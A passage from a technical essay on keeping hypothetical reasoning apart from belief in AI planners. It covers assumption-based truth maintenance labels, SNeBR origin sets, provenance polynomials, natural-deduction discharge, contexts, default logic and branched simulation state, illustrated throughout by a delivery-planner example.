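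An example from de Kleer shows both kinds of deletion. He numbers five assumptions 1 to 5. The label of "x + y = 1" is {{1, 2}, {2, 3, 4}}, the label of "x = 1" is {{1, 3}, {4, 5}}, and {1, 2, 5} is a nogood. Together the two equations give y = 0. Combining each set in the first label with each set in the second gives {1, 2, 3}, {1, 2, 4, 5}, {1, 2, 3, 4} and {2, 3, 4, 5}. The set {1, 2, 3, 4} is deleted because it contains {1, 2, 3}, and {1, 2, 4, 5} is deleted because it contains the nogood. The label of "y = 0" is therefore {{1, 2, 3}, {2, 3, 4, 5}}.

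Circular support needs no special check. Suppose one note in the planner's files gives "the customer expects a delay" as the reason for "order 17 is late", and another gives "order 17 is late" as the reason for "the customer expects a delay". A program that checked only for a justification would accept both statements. Their labels are both {}, because no assumption or premise supports either one. If an assumption does support one of them, the program carries it around the loop once and then stops updating. Doyle's system has to look for such loops and rule them out.

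### Origin sets in SNePS

An ATMS depends on the reasoner to report its justifications. João Martins and Stuart Shapiro wanted the rules of inference to produce the dependencies instead. They built SNeBR, the belief-revision part of a knowledge-representation program called SNePS. In *A Model for Belief Revision* (1988), they describe SNeBR as the first assumption-based system anyone implemented.

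SNeBR stores each statement with an *origin set* of the hypotheses used to derive it, and each inference rule specifies how to calculate the conclusion's origin set. A hypothesis starts with a set containing only itself. If the program has P with origin set o₁ and "if P then Q" with origin set o₂, it may infer Q with origin set o₁ ∪ o₂. If it has derived Q using a hypothesis P, it may infer "if P then Q" with P removed from the origin set. An origin set belongs to one derivation, so it corresponds to a single set in one of de Kleer's labels.

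The two systems also distinguish assumptions from premises differently. In SNeBR, everything a user enters is a hypothesis, including general rules. The origin set of "a 12:15 departure arrives late" therefore contains the 65-minute travel time as well as A. This partly meets the sceptic's point that every belief depends on something. If the van arrives at 12:58 despite a closure, the program can treat the travel time as possibly wrong. But the origin sets are longer, and a reader has to pick out the one assumption that matters.

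SNeBR gives each statement a *restriction set* instead of keeping a central list of nogoods. The restriction set lists the sets of assumptions that would produce a known contradiction if added to the statement's origin set. If we leave out the ordinary facts, "a 12:15 departure arrives late" has the origin set {A} and the restriction set {{B}}. The planner's forecast that the van arrives at 12:55 has the origin set {B}. Before combining the two statements, SNeBR checks whether either one's restriction set lists a set that the other's origin set contains. The first statement's restriction set lists {B}, which the forecast's origin set contains, so SNeBR blocks the inference.

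Martins and Shapiro based the rules on *relevance logic*, which Anderson and Belnap developed to require that a conclusion use its premises. Classical logic allows irrelevant assumptions to enter the record of what a conclusion depends on. The planner can join A and C into "the bridge is closed and truck 2 is repaired", which depends on both. It can then split the sentence and recover "the bridge is closed", which now appears to depend on the truck's repair. If a driver later reports that the bridge is open, the planner will needlessly question the repair. SNeBR lets the program join the two statements but marks the result and does not let the program split it. In an ATMS, minimality would remove the set {A, C}, because "the bridge is closed" already has {A} in its label. This works only if the reasoner has also recorded the shorter derivation.

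An origin set contains exactly the hypotheses that the derivation used. Martins and Shapiro had worked out the rules of proof but not yet a semantics, so they had no proof that the rules lead only from truths to truths. The dependencies are exact for inferences that SNeBR makes itself. When a separate reasoner supplies the justifications, as Shapiro says of Doyle-style systems, no principle of logic connects a statement to its justification.

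### Labels as polynomials

Database researchers developed a very similar structure to show users which rows from several tables a query combined to produce a given answer. Green, Karvounarakis and Tannen (2007), in *Provenance Semirings*, wanted this information for a network of databases that share data. Each participant in the network sets its own conditions for trusting an answer and has to know what to delete when a source row disappears.

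Green and colleagues' method gives every source row a variable. As the query runs, it multiplies the variables of rows that an answer needs together, and if the answer can arise in more than one way, it adds the expressions for each way. The resulting polynomial describes how the answer came about. The calculation works in any *semiring*, a set with an addition and a multiplication that follow the usual laws but need not allow subtraction or division. They showed that several methods others had developed separately, including those for databases with missing values, probabilities or duplicate rows, are special cases of this one. Suciu (2026) explains the general idea by comparison with an ordinary table, which gives each possible row the value 1 if it is present and 0 if it is not. The general version can give a row any value from a chosen semiring.

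The planner found three ways for order 17 to arrive by 13:00, using B alone, C alone, and B with C. The polynomial is

B + C + BC

For labels, two more laws hold. Using an assumption twice is the same as using it once, so x · x = x. An alternative that needs more assumptions adds nothing, so x + xy = x. The polynomial then shrinks to B + C, which is the label {{B}, {C}} in another notation. A nogood is a product equal to 0. For the conclusion that a change of departure time would save the delivery, the calculation is

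A(B + C) = AB + AC = AC

because AB = 0. Multiplying out the brackets corresponds to steps 1 and 2 of the label update, and the extra laws correspond to steps 3 and 4.

The full polynomial can be used to answer questions that the label can't. Gatterbauer's *Principles of scalable data management* lists semirings for counting derivations, setting access levels and calculating confidence scores, and places the polynomials at the most informative end of a hierarchy. Setting both variables to 1 and using ordinary arithmetic gives the number of derivations, which is three. For confidence, one semiring multiplies the scores along each derivation and takes the maximum over the alternatives. If B has a score of 0.9 and C has a score of 0.5, the derivations score 0.9, 0.5 and 0.45, so the result is 0.9, the score of the best single derivation. If the two assumptions are independent, the probability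 that at least one holds is higher, at 0.95.

The label's loss of detail often helps keep suppositions separate from beliefs. If the planner derives the same conclusion from C in five sessions, a count of derivations would rise to five, and a poorly designed program might treat that as growing support. The label stays {{C}}, because nobody has learned anything more about truck 2.

### When labels grow too large

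With n assumptions there are 2ⁿ possible assumption sets, but de Kleer considered his system practical with as many as 1,000 assumptions. It stores only the minimal sets, and whenever it finds a small nogood it can discard many sets at once. He thought it would be hard to construct a problem that forced the system through every set, unless the problem took about as much work to set up or had about as many solutions.

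Problems with many solutions are easy to find in delivery planning, though. Suppose a tour has 20 stops, and the van can reach each stop on time if either the main road there is open or a resident lets it through a private yard. That makes 40 assumptions in total, and each stop's label has two sets. "The whole tour is on time" requires all 20 stops to be on time, so the system has to combine the 20 labels, which gives 2²⁰ or 1,048,576 sets. None contains another and none is a nogood, so the system can't delete any of them.

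*CATMS* (DeCoste and Collins, 1991) shortens such labels by letting one new assumption stand for a whole list of sets. In the tour, the system could treat "the first ten stops are on time" as an assumption F and "the last ten stops are on time" as an assumption G. It separately records the 1,024 sets that imply F and the 1,024 that imply G. The label for the whole tour is then {{F, G}}, and the system stores 2,048 sets for the two halves instead of more than a million for the whole.

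The system does the postponed work when someone asks a question. To find out whether the tour is on time under an assumption set E, it calculates the *closure* of E, which consists of E and every assumption that follows from it. If the closure contains F and G, the answer is yes. The amount of compression is adjustable. DeCoste and Collins got good results on many problems by introducing a new assumption whenever a combination would have produced more than about 50 sets.

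They compared their system with de Kleer's own program by running each inside a program that reasons about physical processes. One problem concerned liquid flowing between two containers, and the other concerned a mechanical linkage.

| | Containers, standard | Containers, compressed | Linkage, standard | Linkage, compressed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Average sets per label | 1.73 | 1.15 | 9.91 | 1.46 |
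| Assumption sets in total | 188 | 135 | 4,270 | 810 |
| Nogoods | 85 | 52 | 1,514 | 198 |
| Running time (seconds) | 36.4 | 33.5 | 479.9 | 244.4 |

Compression made little difference to the small problem. In the linkage problem, it removed about four-fifths of the assumption sets and halved the running time. The time fell less than the number of sets, partly because compression makes queries slower and partly because the new program lacked some of the old one's fast set operations. Both problems come from a single application, and the linkage problem had prompted the work, so gains elsewhere could be smaller. Compression also can't help a program that queries exponentially many assumption sets.

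Compressing labels also creates a problem for an agent that uses them to decide what to believe. The label {{F, G}} is correct, but a reader can't tell from it that the punctual tour depends on 20 open roads or private yards. F looks like an assumption the planner chose, but it is a conclusion drawn from other assumptions. DeCoste and Collins acknowledge that some diagnostic programs need the full labels, and that their system would have to expand those labels or leave them uncompressed. A planner that saves conclusions would need to do the same before writing a label into a note for a later session.

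### What the justifications leave out

All four properties of a label are relative to J, the justifications received so far. De Kleer claims no more than this for his system. If the reasoner reports its steps badly, the update procedure still works as intended but produces a misleading label.

The most dangerous error is to leave out an antecedent. Suppose the reasoner justifies "a 12:15 departure arrives late" with the 65-minute travel time and the 13:00 deadline, but omits that the van takes the south route only because of A. The reported antecedents are all premises, so the label is {{}} and the conclusion holds in every context. The planner has leaked an assumption despite having a truth maintenance system. Leaving out a whole justification does less harm. If the planner never reports the 11:15 departure by the south route, "order 17 can arrive by 13:00" has the label {{B}}. In the context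 {A, C}, the planner would give up on a delivery it could make, but it would not believe anything false.

The reasoner also can't report an assumption that nobody has named. The 11:15 plan assumes that the south road is passable. If D stands for this assumption, the label of "order 17 can arrive by 13:00" should be {{B}, {C, D}}, and the order is no longer safe in the context {A, C}. De Kleer says deciding which assumptions to create can be difficult, and he leaves it to the reasoner or its designer.

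Differences in wording also cause trouble, because the system treats statements as symbols. "Order 17 is late" and "delivery 17 is delayed" have separate labels unless the reasoner recognizes them as the same statement, so a nogood that removes one may leave the other in place. This is fairly easy to avoid only when programs write their conclusions in a fixed notation rather than in ordinary sentences.

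If a planner can't rely on its own record of which assumptions it used, as may be the case when a language model writes the justifications, it can cautiously attach every assumption in the current context to each conclusion it draws there. In the context {A, C}, "a 12:15 departure arrives late" would get the label {{A, C}}, which includes A even if the planner forgets that it used A. The label is still sound as long as the reasoning doesn't use defaults, because whatever follows from A also follows from A and C together. But it is no longer complete, so the planner would fail to expect a late arrival when the bridge closes and truck 2 is still in the workshop. Whenever the conclusion turned out wrong, the planner would also suspect the assumption about the truck's repair, which is the kind of misplaced blame that Martins and Shapiro designed their rules to prevent.

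## What may be concluded once the assumption is dropped

The label {{A}} marks a conclusion that holds if the bridge closes. When the planner stops supposing a closure, it has to decide what to keep from that reasoning. Logicians have had an answer for strict deduction since 1934, when Gerhard Gentzen and Stanisław Jaśkowski independently described natural deduction. *Natural Deduction Systems in Logic* (Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, 2021) explains that most writers distinguish this method from others by its use of *subproofs*, stretches of argument that depend on a temporary premise. Jaśkowski drew a box around each subproof and put the supposition on its top line. Once the box is finished, no line inside it may justify a line outside.

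Only a few rules let us draw a conclusion outside the subproof, and they take the whole subproof as their premise. These rules *discharge* the supposition, which means the new line no longer depends on it.

### Conditional introduction

If a subproof starts with A and reaches L, the reasoner may write "if A then L" outside it. The planner's proof appears below in a notation that goes back to a 1957 textbook by Patrick Suppes. The numbers on the left work like an origin set in SNeBR.

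| Rests on | Line | Statement | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| {1} | 1 | Order 17 leaves at 12:15 and is due at 13:00 | Store |
| {2} | 2 | The only route that avoids the bridge takes 65 minutes | Store |
| {3} | 3 | The bridge is closed from 12:00 | Supposed |
| {2, 3} | 4 | The trip takes 65 minutes | 2, 3 |
| {1, 2, 3} | 5 | Order 17 will be late | 1, 4 |
| {1, 2} | 6 | If the bridge is closed from 12:00, order 17 will be late | 3, 5 |

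Line 6 discharges the supposition, so the 3 disappears from its set. In the first section, the planner instead copied line 5 out of the subproof and dropped the 3 from its set. That step is invalid because on an afternoon when the bridge stays open, lines 1 and 2 are true but line 5 is false.

The reasoner also has to be careful about what goes into a subproof. Ordinary natural deduction allows any earlier line from outside. If the planner's store lists "the bridge stays open until 13:00" as a plain belief, supposing A produces a contradiction, and in classical logic everything follows from a contradiction. The planner could then prove both that order 17 arrives late if the bridge closes and that it arrives on time if the bridge closes. Logics of necessity use *strict* subproofs, which, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy explains, admit an outside statement only if its truth does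 not depend on any special feature of the actual world. This would exclude the travel times, which the planner needs. The planner has to let the travel times in and keep the forecast about the bridge out, but the rules of deduction don't determine which beliefs to exclude.

### Reductio

If supposing A leads to a contradiction, the reasoner may conclude that A is false. Say a driver reports that she crossed the bridge at 12:20. The planner supposes that the bridge has been closed since 12:00 and infers that nobody crossed it at 12:20, which contradicts the report. It can then record that the supposition is false. This conclusion rests on the driver's report and the premise that nobody can cross a closed bridge, but not on the supposition.

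The result is different if the planner derives the contradiction using B, its assumption that the bridge stays open until 13:00. Discharging A then gives "the bridge is not closed from 12:00", which still depends on B. If the planner also discharges B, it can conclude only that A and B are not both true, which a truth maintenance system records as the nogood {A, B}. Neither result establishes whether the bridge will actually be closed.

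A contradiction may also have nothing to do with the supposition. If the store wrongly lists truck 2 as both in the workshop and on the road, the planner can suppose A, point to this contradiction and "refute" the closure. The textbook *Logic Primer* allows this, calling it *vacuous discharge*. An earlier system by E. J. Lemmon does not, but the textbook points out that a few trivial extra steps get the same result there. A planner should therefore check that the contradiction's label includes A before it treats A as refuted. It should also not treat an unwelcome result, such as a late delivery, as a contradiction, because such a result is not evidence against the closure.

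### Proof by cases

A reasoner who knows that A or B is true, and can derive the same conclusion from each, may assert that conclusion without assuming either. If the bridge closes at 12:00, the van takes the south route and arrives at 13:20. If the bridge stays open until 13:00, the van takes the north route and arrives at 12:55. In both cases the van arrives by 13:30, so the planner might want to promise the customer that time.

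But the planner doesn't know that A or B is true. The bridge could be open at noon and close at 12:25, before the van gets there. If the van turns around at 12:30, it is back at the depot at 12:45 and arrives by the south route at 13:50. A and B exclude each other, but an afternoon like this fits neither. "The van arrives by 13:30" therefore depends on the further assumption that one of the two cases will occur, and its label should include that assumption.

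One way to cover every case is to reason from a supposition and then from its negation. The Stanford Encyclopedia describes a system by D'Agostino, Gabbay and Modgil in which this is the only rule that discharges suppositions. The planner would have to show that the van arrives by 13:30 if the bridge is closed from noon, and also if it is not. The second proof fails because "not closed from noon" includes a closure at 12:25.

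The same problem comes up whenever an agent runs several simulations and keeps the conclusions they share. If the van is punctual in all fifty runs, the planner has learned something about those fifty situations, but the number of runs alone doesn't establish how likely the van is to be punctual. If the planner also knows that the situations together have a probability of 95 per cent, and that the van is certain to be punctual in each, it can conclude that the van will be punctual with a probability of at least 95 per cent.

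A conclusion has even weaker support when the arguments for it conflict with each other. Suppose one message reports that a storm has closed the bridge, and another reports that the weather is fine and a crew has closed it for repainting. At least one message is wrong, but both report that the bridge is closed. Logicians call this shared conclusion a *floating conclusion*. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Non-monotonic Logic* (2001) quotes John Horty's advice to accept such conclusions when the value of drawing them is high relative to the harm of being wrong, and to avoid them when "the cost of error rises". Given the two messages, the planner might reasonably ask for a fresh report, but it should hesitate to cancel the afternoon's deliveries.

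### Conclusions that never used the assumption

While exploring the closure, the planner may also notice that the south route takes 25 minutes longer than the north route. This follows from the two travel times alone and doesn't depend on A. In Suppes's notation its set doesn't contain 3, so there is nothing to discharge and the planner can keep it. Jaśkowski's boxes are stricter because they restrict every line inside them, even one that doesn't use the assumption. The planner would have to repeat the subtraction outside the box, which is easy here but could be slow for a result that took an hour to compute.

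Standard logic also lets the planner keep the conclusion "if the bridge closes, the south route takes 25 minutes longer" after dropping the assumption. This is true but misleading, since a later reader may think the closure causes the difference. The relevance logic behind SNeBR would block this conditional, which is sensible for notes that somebody else will read.

### Contexts as objects

Natural deduction works best when the reasoner can write down every supposition. Some contexts, such as a conversation or a story, involve more assumptions than anyone could list. In *Notes on Formalizing Context*, McCarthy therefore treats a context as an object that a program can name and reason about. The basic formula, ist(c, p), means that the proposition p is true in the context c. For example, "Holmes is a detective" is true in the context of the Sherlock Holmes stories, and "Holmes is a Supreme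 Court Justice" is true in the context of US legal history. McCarthy took the notation from R. V. Guha, who wrote his 1991 Stanford thesis on contexts and built them into Cyc, a large database of common-sense knowledge.

A program that has ist(c, p) can enter c and use p there as a plain statement. If it then derives q, it leaves with ist(c, q). McCarthy compares these two steps to making an assumption and discharging it. He also defines assuming(p, c), a context like c in which p is assumed, and writes c0 for the outer context, which contains what the program believes without qualification. The planner can therefore record

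c0 : ist(assuming(A, c0), L)

which is a belief about the closure context and not about this afternoon's delivery.

*Lifting rules* connect what is true in one context with what is true in another, and they often have to change the sentence to fit the second context. In McCarthy's main example, a simple theory of toy blocks uses "on" and "above" without mentioning time, and one of its axioms is that a block is above whatever it is on. A program needs to use the theory in a context c where every such statement also names a situation s.

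1. The program knows in c that block X is on block Y in situation S₀.
2. A lifting rule links this to the plain statement "X is on Y" in a special context for S₀.
3. Another rule makes the theory's axioms available there, so the program derives "X is above Y".
4. A third rule carries the result back to c as "X is above Y in situation S₀".

The planner's line 4 needs a similar change. "The trip takes 65 minutes" is fine inside the closure context, where only one route remains. Outside, it should read "the trip by the south route takes 65 minutes", which no longer mentions A and is correct here because the figure came from the store. But suppose the closure context also includes diverted traffic, and the trip takes 80 minutes there. The same lifting rule would then replace the correct figure for an ordinary day with a wrong one, because a lifting rule is a claim about how two contexts are related,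 and in this case the claim would be false.

Default lifting rules are especially risky for hypothetical contexts. McCarthy considers a relation in which one context specializes another by adding assumptions, and he lets statements pass in both directions unless something marks them as abnormal. Passing facts from the store into the closure context by default is reasonable, since most still hold there. Passing statements back by default would put "order 17 will be late" in the store unless someone had listed it as an exception. For that direction, a planner needs the opposite default, which keeps a statement in the closure context unless a rule specifically allows it to leave.

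McCarthy notes that a conclusion "needs to acquire a suitable pedigree" when the system leaves the inner context. He calls his proposals incomplete and tentative, and does not settle on one logic that would permit all the steps in the blocks example. He also doubts that programs reasoning on their own will work much like an interactive theorem prover, where the user enters and leaves contexts explicitly.

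*Multi-context systems*, which Fausto Giunchiglia and others developed in the 1990s, connect contexts with *bridge rules*. (The name has nothing to do with the bridge on the north route.) Each context has its own language and its own rules of inference, and a bridge rule has its premise in one context and its conclusion in another. The planner could use this one:

from L in the closure context, infer "if A then L" in the store

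The leak in the first section amounts to a different bridge rule:

from L in the closure context, infer L in the store

McCarthy's lifting rules are sentences that hold in some outer context, so a program can derive new ones, question them or adopt them under an assumption. Bridge rules belong to the system that connects the contexts and need not appear in any context. They are therefore less flexible than lifting rules but easier to check. A designer can read every bridge rule whose conclusion goes into the store and delete the bad ones, whereas a program that can derive its own lifting rules can derive a bad one.

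### When the reasoning used "usually"

In classical logic, a conclusion that follows from some premises still follows when one adds more. So whatever else the planner learns about the afternoon, line 6 of the proof will still follow from lines 1 and 2. Most everyday conditionals lack this property because they rest on what is usual. In the standard example, someone who learns only that Tweety is a bird infers that it flies, but gives up the inference on learning that Tweety is a penguin.

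If the planner learns that the bridge is closed, its weather figures give the south road a 59 per cent chance of being passable. If "usually" means more than half the time, the planner can record "if the bridge is closed, the south road is usually passable". Three familiar inferences from this conditional lead to false conclusions.

| Step | Conclusion | Actual probability |
|---|---|---|
| Add the fact that there is a storm | If the bridge is closed in a storm, the road is usually passable | 40% |
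| Chain it with "in a storm, the bridge usually closes" (90%) | In a storm, the road is usually passable | 40% |
| Reverse it | If the road is flooded, the bridge is usually open | 30% |

Kraus, Lehmann and Magidor, in *Nonmonotonic Reasoning, Preferential Models and Cumulative Logics*, reject all three steps as general rules for "if A, normally Q". They instead accept a weaker principle, *cautious monotonicity*, on which a conclusion still holds after one adds a fact that one already had reason to expect. They also accept *Cut*, which lets a reasoner add a plausible conclusion to the premises and reason from it with no loss of confidence. Both principles can fail if "normally" means that a probability exceeds some threshold. If each of four steps holds 80 per cent of the time given the ones before it, all four hold together only 41 per cent of the time. A planner that records the conclusion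 of a long chain of defaults as a single "if A, normally Q" may therefore record a claim that is more likely false than true.

The position of "normally" matters too. "If the bridge closes, the van normally arrives on time" is false for a 12:15 departure. "Normally, if the bridge closes, the van arrives on time" is true if "if" is read as in classical logic, because the conditional after "normally" then holds on every afternoon when the bridge stays open, which is 86.5 per cent of them. Kraus and colleagues make the same point with penguins. Normally, a bird either is not a penguin or flies, but this gives no reason to expect a penguin to fly.

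This affects how the planner should discharge an assumption. In the main system that Kraus and colleagues propose, a reasoner who has "given K and A, normally Q" may infer "given K, normally (if A then Q)", but the reverse inference is invalid. If the planner keeps only the second statement and the bridge then closes, it can't recover Q, even though it had already derived Q for that case. When a derivation uses defaults, the planner should therefore keep the first statement.

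Proof by cases still works in this system, but only if the cases concern the world and not what the reasoner knows. It can fail under a reading that Kraus and colleagues discuss, in which "if A, normally Q" means "if A is all I know, it is sensible to suppose Q". Suppose the transport authority announces the state of the bridge only during emergencies. If the planner learned that the bridge was closed, it could suspect an emergency, and likewise if it learned that the bridge was open. But knowing only that the bridge is either open or closed gives it no reason to suspect one.

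### Three records worth keeping

The planner may keep three kinds of record from a hypothetical context, besides the conclusions that never depended on the assumption.

| Record | The planner's entry | What supports it |
|---|---|---|
| Conditional | If the bridge is closed from 12:00, a 12:15 departure normally arrives at 13:20 | The travel time and the usual state of the south road |
| Refutation | The bridge was not closed from 12:00 | The driver's report from 12:20 |
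| Simulation result | Run 42, given a closure at 12:00, a 12:15 departure and 65 minutes for the south route, returned an arrival time of 13:20 | The log of run 42 |

The conditional is the most useful conclusion for planning. If a later session has separate evidence of a closure, that evidence and the conditional together support expecting a late delivery, provided the session has no information about anything unusual on the south road. The entry also needs to include the kind of supposition the conditional came from.

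A refutation is an ordinary belief about the bridge, and the planner can act on it without supposing anything. It depends on the premises that produced the contradiction. If the driver's clock was an hour fast, she crossed at 11:20 and the refutation fails. The planner also can't treat a failure to refute A as support for A, because many false suppositions are consistent with everything in the store.

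The simulation result describes something that happened on a computer, so it stays true even if the bridge never closes, the south road floods, or the simulator has a bug. In McCarthy's notation, run 42 is a context, and the result is what was true in it. A later session therefore needs a reason to trust the simulator in cases like this one before it can turn the result into a conditional about the roads. It also needs the inputs, because without them it can't tell whether the 13:20 arrival was for a 12:15 departure or for one an hour earlier on a flooded road.

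## Keeping simulated state apart from real state

A simulation changes state as it runs. In run 42, the planner closed a bridge, moved a van along the south route and marked order 17 as delivered at 13:20. Labels suit a reasoner that derives one statement from another, but a simulator usually overwrites values as it goes, and nothing in the entry "order 17: delivered 13:20" shows that a simulator wrote it. Programmers therefore give the simulation a *branch*, a separate copy or overlay of the agent's state, and let it make changes only there.

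### Opening and closing a branch

Suppose the planner is checking whether it could still deliver order 17 on time if the bridge closed at noon and the garage finished truck 2 by 11:00. It does this in five steps.

1. **Fix the base.** The planner picks one version of its store, say the version from 10:30. The branch keeps using this *snapshot* even if the store changes later.
2. **Record changes in an overlay.** The overlay starts out empty. Whenever the simulation changes a value, the new value goes into the overlay and the snapshot stays as it was.
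3. **Read through the overlay.** When the simulation needs a value, it looks in the overlay first and uses the snapshot only if the overlay has no entry.
4. **Block outside effects.** If the simulation tries to notify a customer, the branch records the message without sending it and makes up a reply if the simulation needs one.
5. **Discard or keep.** The planner deletes the overlay or copies selected entries out of it.

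| Item | Snapshot | Overlay | What the simulation reads |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bridge after 12:00 | Open (assumed) | Closed | Closed |
| Truck 2 at 11:00 | In the workshop | Ready | Ready |
| Departure of order 17 | 12:15 | 11:15 | 11:15 |
| Loading slot at 12:00 | Reserved for order 17 | Removed | No slot |
| South route | 65 minutes | No entry | 65 minutes |

The overlay has to record removals explicitly. If it had no entry for the loading slot, the simulation would read the reservation from the snapshot and treat it as still in force. An overlay otherwise takes little storage, because fifty what-if runs can share one snapshot and store only their differences.

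Blocking outside effects is difficult because asking a question can also have effects. For example, asking a garage for its next free slot may reserve the slot. A branch can safely read a saved copy of the garage's calendar instead, but it will miss any changes made after the copy was saved.

Leaks happen at the fifth step. The overlay in the table contains two assumptions about the world, the closed bridge and the repaired truck, and two decisions, the earlier departure and the cancelled loading slot. If the result is good, the planner can adopt the decisions, provided that truck 2 really is ready by then. It can't adopt the closed bridge, because it doesn't control whether the bridge is open. Tools that merge one version of a file into another normally copy every change that doesn't conflict, so merging the overlay this way would record both assumptions as facts. The planner should instead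 copy the decisions one at a time, save the conditional it has learned and delete the rest.

### Trees of contexts

One branch often leads to another. After supposing a closure, the planner may want to compare leaving early with using a different truck, both of which assume the closure. The contexts form a tree with the real state at the root, and each context inherits from its parent whatever it doesn't change.

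De Kleer's assumption-based system did not originally handle the effects of actions well. It was designed for drawing inferences, and adding an assumption to a context normally only adds conclusions, but an action also makes things false. For example, once the driver loads order 17, the order is no longer in the depot. Programmers soon extended the system with trees of contexts that represent the effects of actions, and used the underlying labels to track what followed in each context.

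We can see roughly how such a tree works by giving each context its own assumption. Let W stand for "the driver has loaded order 17" and N for "nobody has moved order 17 since the snapshot". "Order 17 is in the depot" then has the label {{N}}, and {W, N} is a nogood. A context that includes W therefore can't include N, and in that context the order is no longer in the depot. But the statement keeps its label and still holds in every context where the driver hasn't loaded anything.

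The extension also allowed contexts to merge, which a plain tree does not. Suppose one context assigns truck 2 to order 17, and another assigns it to order 22 at the same time. Each plan works alone, but the merged context contains the assumptions of both. If the reasoner has reported that one truck can't make two trips at once, the system recognizes the merged context as inconsistent. Otherwise, the system allows the merge, and the planner assigns the same truck to two customers at once.

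### What a branch should carry with it

Liu and colleagues, whose untested proposal for indexing business records came up in the first section, write a hypothetical branch as

F = ⟨base, Δ, assumptions, scope, outputs⟩

The *base* is a fixed snapshot, and Δ is the set of changes. The *scope* limits where the changes apply, and all other premises stay the same. For the planner, the scope might be this afternoon's deliveries, so a closure at noon doesn't affect tomorrow's schedule. The *outputs* must separate conclusions that follow from existing facts ("the south route takes 65 minutes"), conclusions that depend on the added assumptions ("a 12:15 departure arrives late"), and conditions that remain unmet ("truck 2 must be ready").

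Listing the assumptions separately from the changes is useful because one assumption can produce many changes. For example, assuming the bridge is closed may change the travel times of eight trips. A reader who saw only the new times could mistake them for measurements.

Choosing a base also involves two times. Liu and colleagues distinguish the time a question is about from the *knowledge cutoff*, the latest time at which information may have arrived. Suppose the bridge closes at 12:00 but the notice reaches the planner at 12:30. If a manager later asks whether it was sensible to send the van north at 12:15, the base should describe the roads at 12:15 using only what the planner knew then. If she asks where the van would have had to go, the base should include the notice. A snapshot labeled only "12:15" could be either, and a branch built on the wrong one would lead the manager to blame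 the planner for ignoring a notice it had not received.

### When the base changes

Real state can change while a long simulation is running. Suppose the planner opens a branch in which the bridge is closed from noon, and the branch reads from the live store instead of a snapshot. It reads that order 17 leaves at 12:15. A dispatcher then moves the departure to 11:30 and the deadline to 12:40. The branch reads the new deadline, combines it with the old departure time, and concludes that a closure would make the order forty minutes late. That was never the right answer, because the order would have been twenty minutes late under the old schedule and would be five minutes early under the new one.

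A fixed snapshot prevents this mixture, but the branch's answer then describes a schedule that no longer exists. The planner can keep the result as a record of the earlier version, or apply the same overlay to the new version and run the simulation again. It should not copy the old result into the new store just because nobody else has edited that entry. The dispatcher changed the departure and the deadline, while the branch wrote only an arrival time, so a check for two edits to the same entry would find no conflict.

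Checking what the branch read would catch the dispatcher's change but could miss a new opportunity. If truck 5 becomes free while the branch is open, order 17 may become deliverable, even though no existing conclusion depends on that truck. Liu and colleagues argue more generally that after an update, a system must follow recorded dependencies to find conclusions that have lost support and also reason forward from whatever is new. When the system can't tell how far a change reaches, they recommend recomputing everything in the affected part of the store. They also recommend rechecking the relevant premises just before an agent uses a tool, since time may have passed between reading a record and acting on it.

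### Storage without authority

A planner has reasons to keep some branches, even though deleting them all would keep the store clean. Run 42 may be worth checking later, and a rejected suggestion may help explain an accident. *Beyond Memory* (He and Yu, 2026) proposes a design called the Continuity Kernel, which lets an agent keep such material without treating it as true. Each line of accepted state has a *head*, which identifies its current version. An object has authority only if a reader can reach it by following references from the head. Proposed changes, records of failed attempts and isolated material may be in the same database, but a reader can't reach them from the head.

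Language models, tools and human operators can all propose changes. Each proposal specifies the exact head it would replace, the operations to carry out and the evidence required. Slow work, such as calling a model or fetching a web page, happens first. A short database transaction then checks whether everything is still current and records one of four results.

| Result | Effect | A case in the planner |
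|---|---|---|
| Commit | Installs the new version and moves the head | The dispatcher has approved the earlier departure and nothing else has changed |
| Reject | Leaves the accepted state alone | Someone changed the schedule after the planner prepared its proposal |
| Quarantine | Stores the material out of reach of the head | The policy wants a suspicious closure notice isolated |
| Defer | Leaves the accepted state alone | The service that confirms closures is not responding |

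The design rejects a proposal if anything in its base has changed. Two heads count as equal only if every field matches, so a proposal about order 17 fails even if only order 30 has changed in the meantime. In a busy dispatch office, the planner might have to prepare many proposals twice. Splitting the store into smaller lines of state would reduce these collisions, but the planner would then have to name every other record its conclusion relied on, and reasoners tend to get that bookkeeping wrong.

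The kernel also checks each proposal against the permissions in force before the proposed change. For example, if the planner doesn't have the right to mark orders late, the kernel rejects a proposal that both grants the planner that right and marks order 17 as late.

He and Yu use "branch" for any line of state with its own head, including the one that describes the real world. A planner could therefore open a second branch for the closure and accept simulated deliveries there. Those deliveries would have authority within that branch, but the planner would still need to know which branch describes the actual afternoon. The kernel doesn't merge branches automatically. Reconciling two branches requires a new proposal that names the exact head of each.

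Restoring an old version works similarly. The kernel copies the old contents into a new version that follows the current one, and current permissions stay in force. Restoring a version can't unsend a message, so an external action should go into the store as an intention for a separate program to carry out, preferably so that repeating a request does no harm. He and Yu acknowledge that no local procedure can combine an irreversible action and an unrelated remote system into one all-or-nothing step.

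They checked the protocol with a small executable model that explored every sequence of up to seven steps. It reached 2,808,230 states without breaking any of the rules they had encoded. This is decent evidence that the rules fit together, though it doesn't cover database crashes or longer sequences. The kernel also governs only the state behind its boundary. If the planner's software searches the whole database for sentences about order 17 and pastes them into a prompt, an isolated sentence can still reach the language model. The policy may also approve a false memory, which the kernel will then install with a valid history. Deciding what evidence the policy should require is a separate question.

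### Predictions that cannot approve a plan

Planners also have to deal with unknown facts, such as whether the south road is passable right now. The planner can send someone to look, which is slow, or predict the answer, which may be wrong. *Active Epistemic Control for Query-Efficient Verified Planning* (Qu, 2026) describes an agent that does both and stores its observations separately from its predictions.

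Its *grounded store*, w, contains the initial observations and whatever the agent has since learned by interacting with its environment. Its *belief store*, ŵ, contains predictions, each with an uncertainty estimate. Despite the store's name, these are tentative guesses that the agent never treats as true. The grounded store more closely matches what we have called the authoritative store. The agent treats a fact that appears in neither store as unknown rather than false.

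A predictor takes the grounded facts and a proposition p, such as "the road is passable". It returns μ, an estimate of how likely p is to be true, and σ, a measure of the uncertainty in that estimate.

1. A language model proposes a few plans and lists the *preconditions* of each, the facts that have to hold for the plan to work.
2. The agent picks a precondition p that it has neither observed nor predicted, and asks the predictor for μ and σ.
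3. If μ is within a margin ε of 0.5, or σ is above a threshold τ, the agent investigates p in the environment. It adds the answer to w, along with anything else it discovered, and drops every plan that needed a different answer.
4. Otherwise it rounds μ to true or false, stores the prediction in ŵ and drops every plan that needed the opposite.
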